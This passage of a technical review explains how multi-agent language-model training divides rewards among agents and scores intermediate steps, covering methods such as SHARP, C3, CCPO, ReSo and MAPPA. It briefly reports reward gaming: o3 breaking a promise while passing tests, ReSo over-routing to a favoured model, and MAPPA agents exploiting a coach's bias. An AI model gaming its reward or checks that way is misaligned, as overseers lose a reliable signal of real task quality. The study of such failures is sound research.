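| Proving a theorem that someone else has stated | A proof checker | A proof of the wrong statement, or one that nobody understands |
| Writing a function such as the median program | Random inputs and a trusted program | Rare errors, or code that is hard to maintain |
| Solving a mathematics problem | An answer key | A right number from wrong reasoning |
| Changing a large program | The project's tests | Damage to features that the tests don't cover |
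| Auditing a model | A judge | Alarming claims without enough evidence |

A better check can help even with audits. Rosu and Wang replaced their first rewards with a judge that compared two investigations of the same model, and they used models with nothing to find for half of the training. The small auditor rarely accused a harmless model and scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

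A test of the finished product can't enforce instructions about how to do the work. If o3 breaks its promise but still writes a correct program, the program will get full marks on even a perfect test suite.

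## How can a final reward be divided among agents and messages?

A final check can show that the median team's program works, but not whether the planner, the coder or the checker deserves the credit. If all three receive the same reward, each learns from a noisy signal, and an agent that does little is still rewarded for its teammates' work. Some methods therefore keep the outside check but give each agent, or each message, its own share of the result. These methods are still rare. In Zhang's survey of credit assignment for language models, which covers work up to July 2026, only four of the 56 core methods are for teams.

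### Would the team have succeeded without the agent?

Two older ideas underlie most of these methods. In 2001, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described the difference reward. It compares the team's reward with the reward it would have received if one agent had taken a fixed default action, such as staying silent:

Dᵢ = R(a) − R(a, with agent i's action replaced by the default)

Here a stands for the actions of all the agents. If the median program passes its tests only because of the checker's comment, the checker's difference reward is 1 − 0 = 1. If the program would have passed anyway, the checker gets 0, so a lazy agent earns nothing. The second term doesn't depend on what the agent did, so an agent can increase its difference reward only by increasing the team's reward.

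COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, is a 2018 method by Foerster and colleagues. It replaces the default with an average over everything the agent might have done:

Aᵢ = Q(a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) × Q(a, with agent i's action replaced by a′)

The sum covers every possible action a′, πᵢ(a′) is the probability that agent i chooses a′, and Q is a critic's estimate of the team's expected reward. Suppose a planner picks one of three plans with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic estimates their rewards at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The probability-weighted average is 0.54, so the plans' advantages are +0.26, −0.14 and −0.44.

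The two measures can disagree. If the team would earn 0.1 with no plan, the second plan has a difference reward of +0.3 but a COMA advantage of −0.14, because it is better than no plan but worse than what the planner usually writes. COMA also needs a list of possible actions, which a simple game has but a planner that writes free text doesn't.

### Shapley values

For example, a solver might answer 50% of problems correctly on its own, a checker 10%, and the two together 70%. With neither agent, the success rate is 0.

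| | Solver | Checker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate alone | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Difference reward | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Shapley value | (0.50 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.55 | (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15 | 0.70 |

The difference rewards add up to more than the team achieved. Working together adds 0.10 to what the agents achieve separately, and each difference reward includes the full 0.10. The sum can also be too small. Two identical solvers that always make the same mistakes would each get a difference reward of 0, even if the pair answered 70% of problems correctly.

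The Shapley value, from game theory, fixes the total by averaging over every order in which the agents could join the team. The solver adds 0.50 if it joins first and 0.60 if it joins second, so its value is 0.55. For n agents, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S with i) − v(S))

where S runs over every group that doesn't include agent i, |S| is the size of the group, and v is a group's success rate. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

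Measuring v for every group takes many runs. Three agents form 8 possible groups (counting the empty one), ten form 1,024, and twenty form more than a million. Each group also needs several runs because the results vary by chance. Sampling only some of the joining orders reduces the number of runs. With ten agents and 20 sampled orders, it still takes about 200 runs, whereas difference rewards take 11, one with the full team and one without each agent.

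Shares that add up exactly are useful for dividing a payment, but they aren't necessarily better for training. Suppose a change to the checker raises its solo success rate from 10% to 20% but lowers the team's from 70% to 65%. The checker's difference reward falls from 0.20 to 0.15, but its Shapley value rises from 0.15 to (0.20 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.175, even though the team has become worse. This happens because Shapley values partly reward an agent for its work in smaller groups, including ones that nobody plans to use.

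### SHARP: hiding one worker at a time

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a training method named after Shapley values. A planner gives subtasks to workers, which search the web or run Python code, and all the agents share one model. Each worker's reward is

0.9 × team result + 0.9 × marginal credit + 0.1 × average score for its tool calls

The team result is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. To calculate a worker's marginal credit, SHARP hides that worker's contribution, keeps the rest of the run, and gets a new final answer. The credit is the original result minus the result for the new answer. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as 0.

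Suppose a run with three workers succeeds and every tool call is valid. The answer would be wrong without the first worker, but still right if either of the others were removed. The first worker gets 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9 and the others get 1.0 each. If a run fails but would have succeeded without a particular worker, that worker gets −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. SHARP can therefore learn from a group of attempts that all failed, which isn't possible with a shared reward.

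The marginal credit is a difference reward, despite its name. It compares the full team only with teams that are missing one worker, so it avoids the heavy computation of Shapley values but doesn't divide the final reward exactly. If two workers independently find the same essential fact, neither gets any marginal credit, and the planner gets no bonus for them. The rule therefore discourages backups as well as wasted work.

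The researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset where each question requires several facts. The table gives scores on 200 other MuSiQue questions and on three benchmarks not used in training. MATPO trains a similar team of agents with a shared reward.

| System | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and workers, untrained | 38.2 | 27.5 | 7.4 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
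| One agent trained with GRPO | 45.9 | 28.0 | 7.5 | 30.2 | 27.9 |
| MATPO | 47.0 | 31.7 | 7.5 | 37.1 | 30.8 |
| SHARP | 50.8 | 33.7 | 8.5 | 37.3 | 32.6 |

The paper's main reported result is a 14.05% relative improvement over the average of four multi-agent systems, one of them untrained. Compared with MATPO alone, the gain is 1.75 points, or 5.7%. On MuSiQue, giving marginal credit only to the planner raised the score from 47.0 to 47.6, and giving it only to the workers raised it to 48.0. The full method gained much more than the two parts combined, but its advantage over MATPO is about eight answers out of 200.

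Most worker calls had no measurable effect on the result. After training with SHARP, hiding a worker turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 12.96% of calls and a wrong answer into a correct one in 4.40%. In the other calls (about 83%), the marginal credit was 0, so the worker learned only from the shared result and its tool score.

Flaws in the final check also distort marginal credit. In one of the paper's examples, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties didn't yet exist. Without that report, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper presents the worker as harmful, although it was the most accurate agent in the run.

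### CCPO and SEPO: a Thinker and a Solver

Li and colleagues also use a difference reward, in a method called CCPO, to train their pairs of a Thinker and a Solver. For each problem, the pair makes several joint attempts, and the Solver makes an equal number of attempts alone. The Thinker's raw credit is

Δ = R(joint attempt) − R(solo attempt)

CCPO can't remove the Solver in the same way because there would be no final answer, so the Solver's reward is a weighted mix of the rescaled joint and solo results. The joint result gets more weight if the Thinker has helped more in the past, so a Solver with an unhelpful partner learns mostly from working alone. If Δ has averaged 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the default settings put 55% of the weight on the joint result and 45% on the solo result.

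Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result doesn't bias the Thinker's training, provided that the solo result doesn't depend on the Thinker's message. Subtracting it can also reduce noise. But the proof compares CCPO with a reward that has no baseline, whereas GRPO already subtracts the group's average. Suppose four joint attempts score 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the solo attempts paired with them score 1, 0, 1 and 0. The differences are 0, 1, 0 and 0. After GRPO subtracts their average, the Thinker's messages get −0.25, +0.75, −0.25 and −0.25.

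Two messages that led to correct answers get the same negative score as the message that led to a wrong one, only because the Solver happened to succeed in the solo attempts paired with them. Over many attempts, these chance differences average out, and the Thinker's messages for one problem rank in the same order as under a shared reward. Any gains may come from how CCPO weights different problems or from the Solver's separate reward.

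In the main experiment, each cell gives the accuracy with a shared reward and then with CCPO.

| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 60.0 → 61.0 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.8 → 53.4 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
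| Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.0 → 79.4 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

The gains on MATH500 are consistent but small, between 5 and 11 problems out of 500. AMC23 has only 40 problems, and the large changes on it go in both directions. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could explain many of the differences. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO that weights whole answers rather than tokens, CCPO lowered the MATH500 score of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model from 87.0% to 84.4%.

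Li and colleagues' other method, SEPO, lets the agents' ratings slightly adjust the answer checker's reward. They also tried it on a mixed pair of agents, OLMo 3 and the smallest Qwen model, where there was no clear winner among SEPO, CCPO and a shared reward. On MATH500 the pair scored 87.4% with SEPO, 87.0% with CCPO and 87.2% with the shared reward. SEPO did best on AMC23, with 82.5% compared with 72.5% for the shared reward, and worst on Minerva Math, with 25.4% compared with 27.9%.

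### C3: replaying the run from a fixed point

A different approach is to keep the agent and change its message. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) called this method C3 in *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration*. The paper had this title in March 2026. A later version is called *The Trace Is the State*, and the results below come from that version.

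C3 follows COMA in comparing an action with the agent's usual alternatives. COMA relies on a critic to estimate how the alternatives would have turned out, whereas C3 runs them. In the main experiments, a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor answers:

1. The Reasoner writes two plans for the same problem.
2. The Actor writes four answers from each plan.
3. An answer checker scores all eight answers, and each plan's score is the average of its four answers.
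4. Each message's advantage is its score minus the average score of the alternatives written at the same point.

Suppose three of the four answers from plan A are correct, but only one of the four from plan B.

| Message | Score | Average of the alternatives | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.50 |
| Plan B | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| A correct answer from plan A | 1 | 0.67 | +0.33 |
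| The wrong answer from plan A | 0 | 1 | −1.00 |
| The correct answer from plan B | 1 | 0 | +1.00 |
| A wrong answer from plan B | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

With a shared reward, all correct answers would get +0.5 and all wrong ones −0.5. C3 gives the Actor more credit for succeeding with a poor plan and more blame for failing with a good one.

Chen and colleagues prove that these advantages are correct on average if the record of the run contains everything that affects what happens next. A team that uses tools therefore has to log the tools' results and side effects, or sample them again, and record any memory the agents keep and any decision about who acts next. This condition is easy to meet when agents only exchange text, although Matteson found that feeding text back into a model can introduce small differences.

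The researchers compared C3 with MAGRPO and with MAPPO, which trains a central critic. All three methods started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and scored eight final answers for each training problem.

| Method | MATH500, 512-token limit | MATH500, 2,048-token limit | AMC23, 2,048-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 88.5% | 75.8% |
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 88.9% | 78.3% |
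| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 89.0% | 76.9% |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% | 81.1% |

With messages limited to 512 tokens, C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.28 points on MATH500 over five training runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.48 to 9.08. The differences on three other benchmarks weren't statistically significant. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the gap on MATH500 was only about half a point, and the untrained team scored higher than any team trained with the shorter limit. Much of the large gain may therefore come from learning to fit a solution into 512 tokens. The MAGRPO figures at the longer limit are from step 250, before its training broke down and left a final model that scored 1.9% on MATH500.

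Chen and colleagues also tested how accurate C3's credit estimates were for the two-agent team. They ran 16 new continuations of each message and ranked the messages by the results. C3's estimates, from four continuations, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this ranking, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on C3's data. A second set of 16 continuations reached 0.73, so C3 was almost as accurate as the test could measure.

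The first agent's messages were much harder to rank consistently in longer chains of agents. When the continuations of those messages were split into two halves, the correlation between the rankings from each half was 0.64 for two agents, 0.16 for three, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. Part of the reason is that the first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, so one version of its message is about as good as another. C3 also needs at least two alternatives at each point. If a designer divides eight alternatives evenly among five agents, some agents get only one and have nothing to compare it with.

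### Sharing credit in successes and finding the first error in failures

Shared successes and shared failures may need different treatment. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Shapley values when a run succeeds and searching for the first error when it fails.

In a successful run, each agent first gets its Shapley value, φ. A judge then labels each of the agent's k messages with a number s. The label is +1 if the message moves in the same direction as the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it moves against it and 0 if it is neutral. The reward for a message is

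r = φ × (1/k + λ × (s − average s))

where λ, at most 0.5, controls how much the labels matter. Suppose an agent has a Shapley value of 0.55 and writes three messages, labelled +1, 0 and −1. With λ = 0.25, they get about 0.32, 0.18 and 0.05, which add up to 0.55. A mistaken label can only move credit between one agent's messages. If an agent did more harm than good, its φ is negative, and the message most typical of its harmful contribution gets the largest penalty.

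In a failed run the Shapley values add up to 0, which Yang and colleagues consider too little guidance. Their method uses binary search to find where the run went wrong, asking a judge at each step whether the run was still on track after a given message. A run of 64 messages takes about six checks. The system then trains on a pair of messages, the harmful one and a better alternative, which comes from an edit or from a similar successful run. A second judge evaluates later messages separately, so an agent that tried to repair the mistake can still get credit.

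If later messages can repair earlier errors, a binary search can miss the first error. Suppose the second of eight messages contains an error, the fourth repairs it, and the sixth introduces another. A search that starts in the middle finds no outstanding error there, so it checks only the later messages and returns the sixth. That message may still be the more useful one to correct, because it caused the final failure.

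Yang and colleagues prove that the message rewards are bounded and add up to the team's score, but they leave all experiments for later work. The proofs don't show that a team trained on these rewards would improve, and the Shapley part can reward an agent that helps small groups but hurts the full team.

### What does removing an agent mean?

These methods differ in how much the other agents can respond when one agent is removed. SHARP keeps what the other workers wrote, even if some of them would have received different subtasks. CCPO lets the Solver write a new answer. Yang and colleagues propose replaying the run up to the removed agent's first turn and then having all the other agents write new messages.

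None of these methods retrains the other agents. In the solver and checker example, the solver may succeed only 50% of the time alone because it has learned to rely on the checker. If it could learn to reach 65% alone, the checker's contribution would be 0.05 rather than 0.20. The 0.20 figure is the right one for the next training update, because that update changes the agents as they are now. The 0.05 figure is more relevant to deciding whether to keep the checker. CCPO partly guards against this dependence by also rewarding the Solver for its solo results.

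Even without retraining, an agent may behave strangely when a message it expects is missing. Chen and colleagues prove that removing a message changes what later agents read in a way that extra runs can't correct. They measured the effect on 150 problems by deleting the first message in a three-agent team. On the 52 problems where the choice of message mattered most, the average change in reward was only 0.02, but the average absolute change was 0.20, some of which is sampling noise. Using a placeholder instead of an empty message made no detectable difference.

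A message's effect can also differ from its apparent quality. Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, had five agents propose answers and a sixth combine them, then removed one proposal at a time. In one problem about rolling metal, all five proposals were wrong. One contained a formula that led to the correct value of 7.00 mm but gave 1.73 mm as its answer. The final answer was right in 13 of 40 attempts with this proposal and in none of 20 without it. Removing one of the other proposals instead made the final answer right in 19 of 20 attempts.

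Such cases are hard to identify reliably. Yang and colleagues selected 73 wrong proposals that had seemed to help Google's Gemma model and tested each again with 20 new comparisons. The retest confirmed 34 of them, while chance would account for at most about 11 to 21. On average, the effects were about a third as large as in the first test, because choosing the most helpful-looking messages also selects lucky results. Given identical input, gpt-oss-120b, the other model in the study, switched between right and wrong answers in 7.3% of comparisons. A method such as SHARP, which compares each run with one altered version, can count this variation as a worker's contribution. The experiment measured how messages affected a fixed model and didn't train a team.

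### Gains at equal computing cost

Extra attempts can improve training even with a shared reward. If a team solves a problem one time in ten, about 43% of groups of eight attempts give GRPO no signal, compared with 19% of groups of sixteen. A method that uses twice as much compute should therefore be compared with a shared reward that gets twice as many attempts.

| Method | Gain over a shared reward | Computing cost | Equal-cost comparison? |
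|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | 1.75 points, average of four benchmarks | Time per training batch rises from 684 to 1,345 seconds | No |
| CCPO | 1.0 to 2.2 points on MATH500 with GRPO | One extra Solver answer and check per joint attempt | No |
| SEPO | Mixed | Agents also write ratings | No |
| C3 | 8.28 points on MATH500 with short answers, about 0.5 with longer ones | Fewer training tokens | Yes, in scored answers |

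SHARP's marginal credit nearly doubles the training time. The trained team offsets some of this by using about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. The paper doesn't compare SHARP with a shared-reward team trained for equally long, so the 1.75 points may partly reflect the extra computing.

For each problem, CCPO uses four joint attempts of two messages each and four solo answers, for a total of 12 messages. Training with a shared reward could use the same number of messages for six joint attempts. Li and colleagues say their comparisons don't equalize the amount of computation each method uses.

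The evidence is strongest for C3. It scores as many answers as MAGRPO and MAPPO but reuses each plan, so eight answers take 10 messages instead of 16. With the longer limit, C3's training used 120 million tokens, compared with 192 million for MAPPO and 214 million for MAGRPO, although MAGRPO's total includes the very long answers its agents wrote after training broke down. A three-agent version of C3 also used fewer tokens and had the best average score. The gain at equal compute is therefore real for small teams on short mathematics problems, but the ten-agent results give little reason to expect it in long chains.

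All these experiments compare new credit rules with fairly simple shared-reward methods. None includes Dr. MAS, which gives every agent the same reward and changes only each agent's baseline. This change needs no extra runs and might produce some of the same gains.

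## How are intermediate steps scored, and what does it improve?

SHARP and C3 work backwards from a run's result to the agents and messages that produced it. A designer can also score the steps directly, for example by checking the planner's plan before anyone writes code. People who favour this approach expect it to make the training signal less noisy, let the system learn from failed runs, assign blame to the agent that made the mistake, and require fewer runs.

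In the example with ten agents, each right 80% of the time, the correlation between one agent's correctness and the shared reward was only 0.17. If a scorer checked each output separately and was right 90% of the time, the correlation between the agent's correctness and its score would be 0.73, and detecting whether an output is good would take about one-eighteenth as many runs. GRPO with a shared reward learns nothing from a group of eight failed runs, but the scorer would still recognise most of the right outputs in those runs.

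But the gain in the example comes entirely from a scorer that is 90% accurate, and much of the research on step rewards has been about finding one.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. The best-known early one comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which compared step labels with final-answer labels on MATH, a set of competition problems. People labelled 800,000 steps, and the researchers trained a model to predict those labels. When they used it to pick one of many solutions to each problem, the pick was correct for 78% of a representative sample of problems, significantly more than with a model trained on final answers. They used the scores only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

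Few developers can afford 800,000 labels. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) scores steps without annotators. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight succeed, the step scores 0.75. Reinforcement learning with these scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on school mathematics and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

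Those figures compare the model before and after training, so they don't separate the effect of step scores from that of reinforcement learning in general. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that automatic step scores had until then improved on outcome scores by only 1% to 2% in reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Setlur and colleagues trace the small gains to what the scores measure. A chance of success reflects everything that happened before a step as well as the step itself. They propose scoring progress, which is the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it:

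| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Score for the chance | Score for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small mistake in a promising solution | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| A good idea in a poor solution | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

A system that keeps the steps with the highest chance of success keeps the mistake and discards the good idea.

The chance of success also depends on which model finishes the solution. If it is the model in training, the progress scores produce the same update on average as the outcome reward alone, because standard training methods already estimate how much each action changes the expected reward. C3, which replays a run with the team's own agents, can therefore make the update less noisy but can't change its average direction.

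Setlur and colleagues use a separate model, the prover, to finish the solutions. A prover that is too strong succeeds after good and bad steps alike, and one that is too weak fails after both, so neither can tell the steps apart. One way to build a suitable prover is to let the original model try K times and keep its best answer. If it succeeds with probability p on each try, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose p is 0.10 after a good step and 0.02 after a bad one:

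| Tries (K) | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The best prover can be weaker than the model being trained. In theory and in experiments, a weaker prover could substantially improve a stronger model, as long as it distinguished between the steps that model tends to write.

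Running the prover after every step would take a lot of compute, so Setlur and colleagues trained a model to predict its progress and added the weighted predictions to the outcome reward. In experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models on mathematics problems, accuracy was more than 6% higher than with an outcome reward model, and training needed about one-fifth to one-sixth as many samples. The trained models also solved some hard problems that the original model did not solve even in a very large number of attempts. This is some of the clearest evidence that step rewards can reduce the number of runs needed for training, though each solution came from a single model.

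*MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) builds a process reward model for teams of agents. It tries several alternatives for each agent's message, continues them to a final answer and records +1 if the answer is correct or −1 if it is wrong. The average result becomes the message's value, and the reward model learns to rank alternatives that started from the same point. The reward model reads the whole conversation, although each agent sees only the messages it sent or received.

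The resulting scores guide a search through possible conversations. With scorers of 7 billion weights and a similar search budget, this search was 4.1 to 14.5 percentage points more accurate, depending on the benchmark, than one that used a model of final outcomes. With scorers of 1.5 billion weights, the advantage was 2 to 3 points. The results show that a model can learn to recognise useful messages from final outcomes alone. Yazdani and colleagues didn't use the scores to train the agents, so they didn't measure how well a team would learn from them.

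### How ReSo scores subtasks

ReSo uses step scores to decide which agent should do which part of a problem. For each question in training, the system works as follows:

1. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion weights splits the question into subtasks and arranges them in a graph that shows which subtasks need the answers to others.
2. For each subtask, the system consults a database of agents. An agent's entry contains its base model, role, prompt and tools, along with its average reward, its average cost and the number of subtasks it has done.
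3. A formula picks three candidates, and each of them answers the subtask.
4. The Collaborative Reward Model scores the answers. The best one goes forward to later subtasks, and the scores update the agents' entries.

The formula in the third step is a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard way to balance using the options that have worked so far against trying neglected ones:

Q = match × (R − βC)

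UCB = Q + c × √(N / n)

Here match is 1 if the agent's description is similar enough to the subtask and 0 otherwise, R is the agent's average reward, C is its cost, and β is the weight given to cost. N is the number of selections so far, n is the number of times this agent was selected, and c, which Zhou and colleagues set to 0.3, controls the bonus for rarely selected agents.

Suppose the system has made 100 selections and two agents match the subtask. One has averaged 0.8 over 50 subtasks and the other 0.5 over four. Ignoring cost, their scores are 0.8 + 0.3 × √2 = 1.22 and 0.5 + 0.3 × √25 = 2.00, so the less successful agent ranks first. The usual formula uses the logarithm of N instead of N, which would give 0.89 and 0.82 and rank the more successful agent first. ReSo's version therefore explores for much longer.

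The Collaborative Reward Model can be a rule that compares the answer with a known one and gives 1 or 0. It can also be a neural network. Zhou and colleagues started with an existing process reward model for mathematics, also from the Qwen family, and fine-tuned it on 5,000 synthetic examples to predict the probability that an agent's answer is correct. Each new score r changes the agent's average to

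R ← (nR + r) / (n + 1)

so an agent that has averaged 0.75 over four subtasks and then scores 0 falls to 0.60. At test time, the system needs no reward model and relies on the records it has built up.

### Synthetic tasks with known subtask answers

Most benchmarks supply only a final answer, so Zhou and colleagues built tasks with a known answer for every subtask. They took problems with numerical answers from MATH and from SciBench, a set of university science problems, and placed them in a random graph. For each connection, they removed a number from the later problem and defined it in terms of an earlier answer, such as "previous answer + 3". One example starts with the surface area of a human body, uses the result to set the wavelength of ultraviolet light in a second problem, and uses that problem's answer to set the stiffness of a muscle fibre in a third. The final answer is the product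 of all three answers.

Easy tasks have three subtasks, medium ones five and hard ones seven. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| System | Math-MAS, easy | Math-MAS, medium | Math-MAS, hard | SciBench-MAS, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 27.5 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 69.2 | 24.7 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 52.7 | 24.7 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| MetaGPT | 30.8 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
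| DyLAN | 40.7 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ReSo | 79.1 | 56.2 | 33.7 | 32.3 |

ReSo solved 30 of the 89 hard mathematics tasks and 20 of the 62 hard science tasks. It had advantages over the other methods, which "completely fail" according to its abstract. MetaGPT, DyLAN and the other rival teams used only GPT-4o, one of the weakest single models on these tasks. ReSo could choose among 63 agents based on five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Zhou and colleagues had also trained ReSo's question-splitting component on 14,500 synthetic tasks of the same kind.

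ReSo also solved more than twice as many hard tasks as DeepSeek-V3, the best single model and a fairer baseline. Some of that lead probably comes from splitting up the problem. Single models solved 80% to 90% of the component problems when given them separately. At 85% accuracy, the chance of solving seven in a row is 0.85⁷, or 32%, which is close to ReSo's score on both hard sets. ReSo may therefore have mostly preserved the models' existing accuracy on separate problems.

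Splitting wasn't enough, however. When Zhou and colleagues gave the same split to a single agent, it solved 4.5% of the hard mathematics tasks. They conclude that cooperation between specialised agents was necessary. The result would be more informative if they had tested each of the five base models this way, since one strong model might have done much better than another.

The differences were smaller on ordinary benchmarks, where there is less to divide into subtasks. ReSo scored 95.7% on GSM8K and 55.8% on GPQA, compared with 95.1% and 53.6% for the best competing method.

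### Does ReSo test its own complaint?

Zhou and colleagues compared three sources of step scores on the science tasks. The exact rule worked best, followed by the fine-tuned reward model, which was slightly ahead of the general Qwen model it was based on. The general model gave inflated scores to Qwen2.5-Max, one of the five base models, so ReSo learned to send that model too many subtasks, including some that other agents would have done better. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking, although it changed which agents were selected rather than how any agent behaved.

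All three versions scored intermediate steps, and the experiment shows that accurate step scores are better than inaccurate ones. It doesn't test the complaint that self-evaluated and outcome-only rewards leave the objective "poorly defined", because no version used either.

Another experiment in the paper comes closer to testing a missing reward. It compared ReSo's choice of agents with two methods that don't learn from a score, which were choosing at random and always choosing the agent whose description best matched the subtask. ReSo did significantly better than both. The experiment didn't include an outcome-only version, which would have been easy to add by giving every agent in a run a score of 1 or 0 for the final answer. Step scores would probably have done better, because outcome scores would be very noisy on a seven-part task that the team usually fails, but the size of the difference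 is unknown.

The exact rule is also the hardest version to use outside the experiment, because it needs a known answer to every subtask. A real request for a median program doesn't include a correct plan to compare with the planner's.

### MAPPA: a coach that scores every action

Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, use a larger language model as a coach, so they don't need subtask answers. Their method, MAPPA, changes the agents' weights, which ReSo does not. After each action, the coach reads the agent's role, input, action and tool outputs, and gives a score from 0 to 10.

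Tool output helps the coach assign blame. In one of the paper's teams, a data engineer prepares a dataset, a modeller trains a prediction model on it, and an analyst submits the predictions. If the analyst's program crashes because a file is missing, the coach checks which files the earlier agents saved. It blames the data engineer if the test dataset is missing and the modeller if the model is missing. SHARP would have to generate an extra answer for each worker, with that worker left out, to provide similar information.

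The coach can also find errors that don't cause a crash. One data engineer agent listed the columns to process before it created two new ones, so its program left out the new ones. The coach described the plan as excellent but the execution as flawed, and gave the action 6 out of 10.

The coach's scores measure the quality of the work, which isn't always the same as progress towards an answer. On a problem about rectangles inside a twelve-sided figure, an agent had the right idea, added a false condition, noticed the mistake and then abandoned the idea. The coach gave it 8 out of 10, mainly for testing and correcting its own assumption. Abandoning the idea might have scored negatively on Setlur and colleagues' measure, because it moved the agent away from the solution.

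MAPPA adds up the scores from each action onwards, so an early action also gets credit for what follows. It then compares these totals with the average over the whole batch, across all tasks and agents. GRPO instead compares attempts at the same prompt, which doesn't suit a team of agents because the later agents rarely receive the same input twice.

The researchers trained two teams of agents on 512 competition problems. In each team, one agent drafted a solution, a second could check it with Python, and a third gave the final answer. All three agents started from the same model but had separate weights.

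| Base model | Test | Before training | Best result during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | AMC | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | AIME 2025 | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | AMC | 78.1% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | AIME 2025 | 49.2% | 66.7% |

AMC and AIME are American school competitions, and AIME is harder. The AMC test had only 32 problems and the AIME test only 30, with four attempts at each problem, and every figure comes from a single training run. Li, Ren and Yan also tested the teams every four steps and reported the best result for each benchmark, which they acknowledge may exaggerate the gains.

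Picking the best of many test results can raise a score substantially. If a team's true accuracy on AIME stayed at 24.2%, its score on 120 attempts would still vary between tests, with a standard deviation of up to about 4 points. Over roughly 26 tests, the best score could easily be 5 points above the true accuracy, which is as large as the smallest gain in the table. Chance is much less likely to explain the rise from 49.2% to 66.7%, or 21 more correct attempts.

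### Data science and the coach's preference for regression

The team with the data engineer worked on DSBench, a collection of data science competitions. It trained on 64 tasks and was tested on six others. Four of the six involved classification, such as predicting whether a patient will have a stroke, and two involved regression, which means predicting a number. An attempt succeeds if the team submits usable predictions.

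| Successful attempts | Before training | After 11 passes | After 21 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Regression | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Total | 12 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

The headline gain of 16.7 percentage points therefore corresponds to four attempts. The paper also reports that quality measures improved by up to 47%. The 47% is the reduction in average error on regression tasks, where each failed attempt counts as a 50% error. Among successful attempts, the error fell only from 7.1% to 6.9% over the same period, so most of the improvement came from fewer failed attempts.

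After the 11th pass, performance on regression tasks kept improving, while performance on classification tasks fell back to its starting level. To find out why, the researchers compared the coach's scores on the two kinds of task.

| Extra points for regression | Before training | After 11 passes | After 21 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | +1.15 | +1.40 | +1.67 |
| Modeller | +0.51 | +1.06 | +1.02 |
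| Analyst | +1.80 | +1.17 | +0.77 |

They hypothesize that the agents learned to exploit a bias in the coach. A post announcing the work, *How to train any multiagent systems end-to-end from AI feedback*, states more definitely that the agents "optimized for the coach, not the task".

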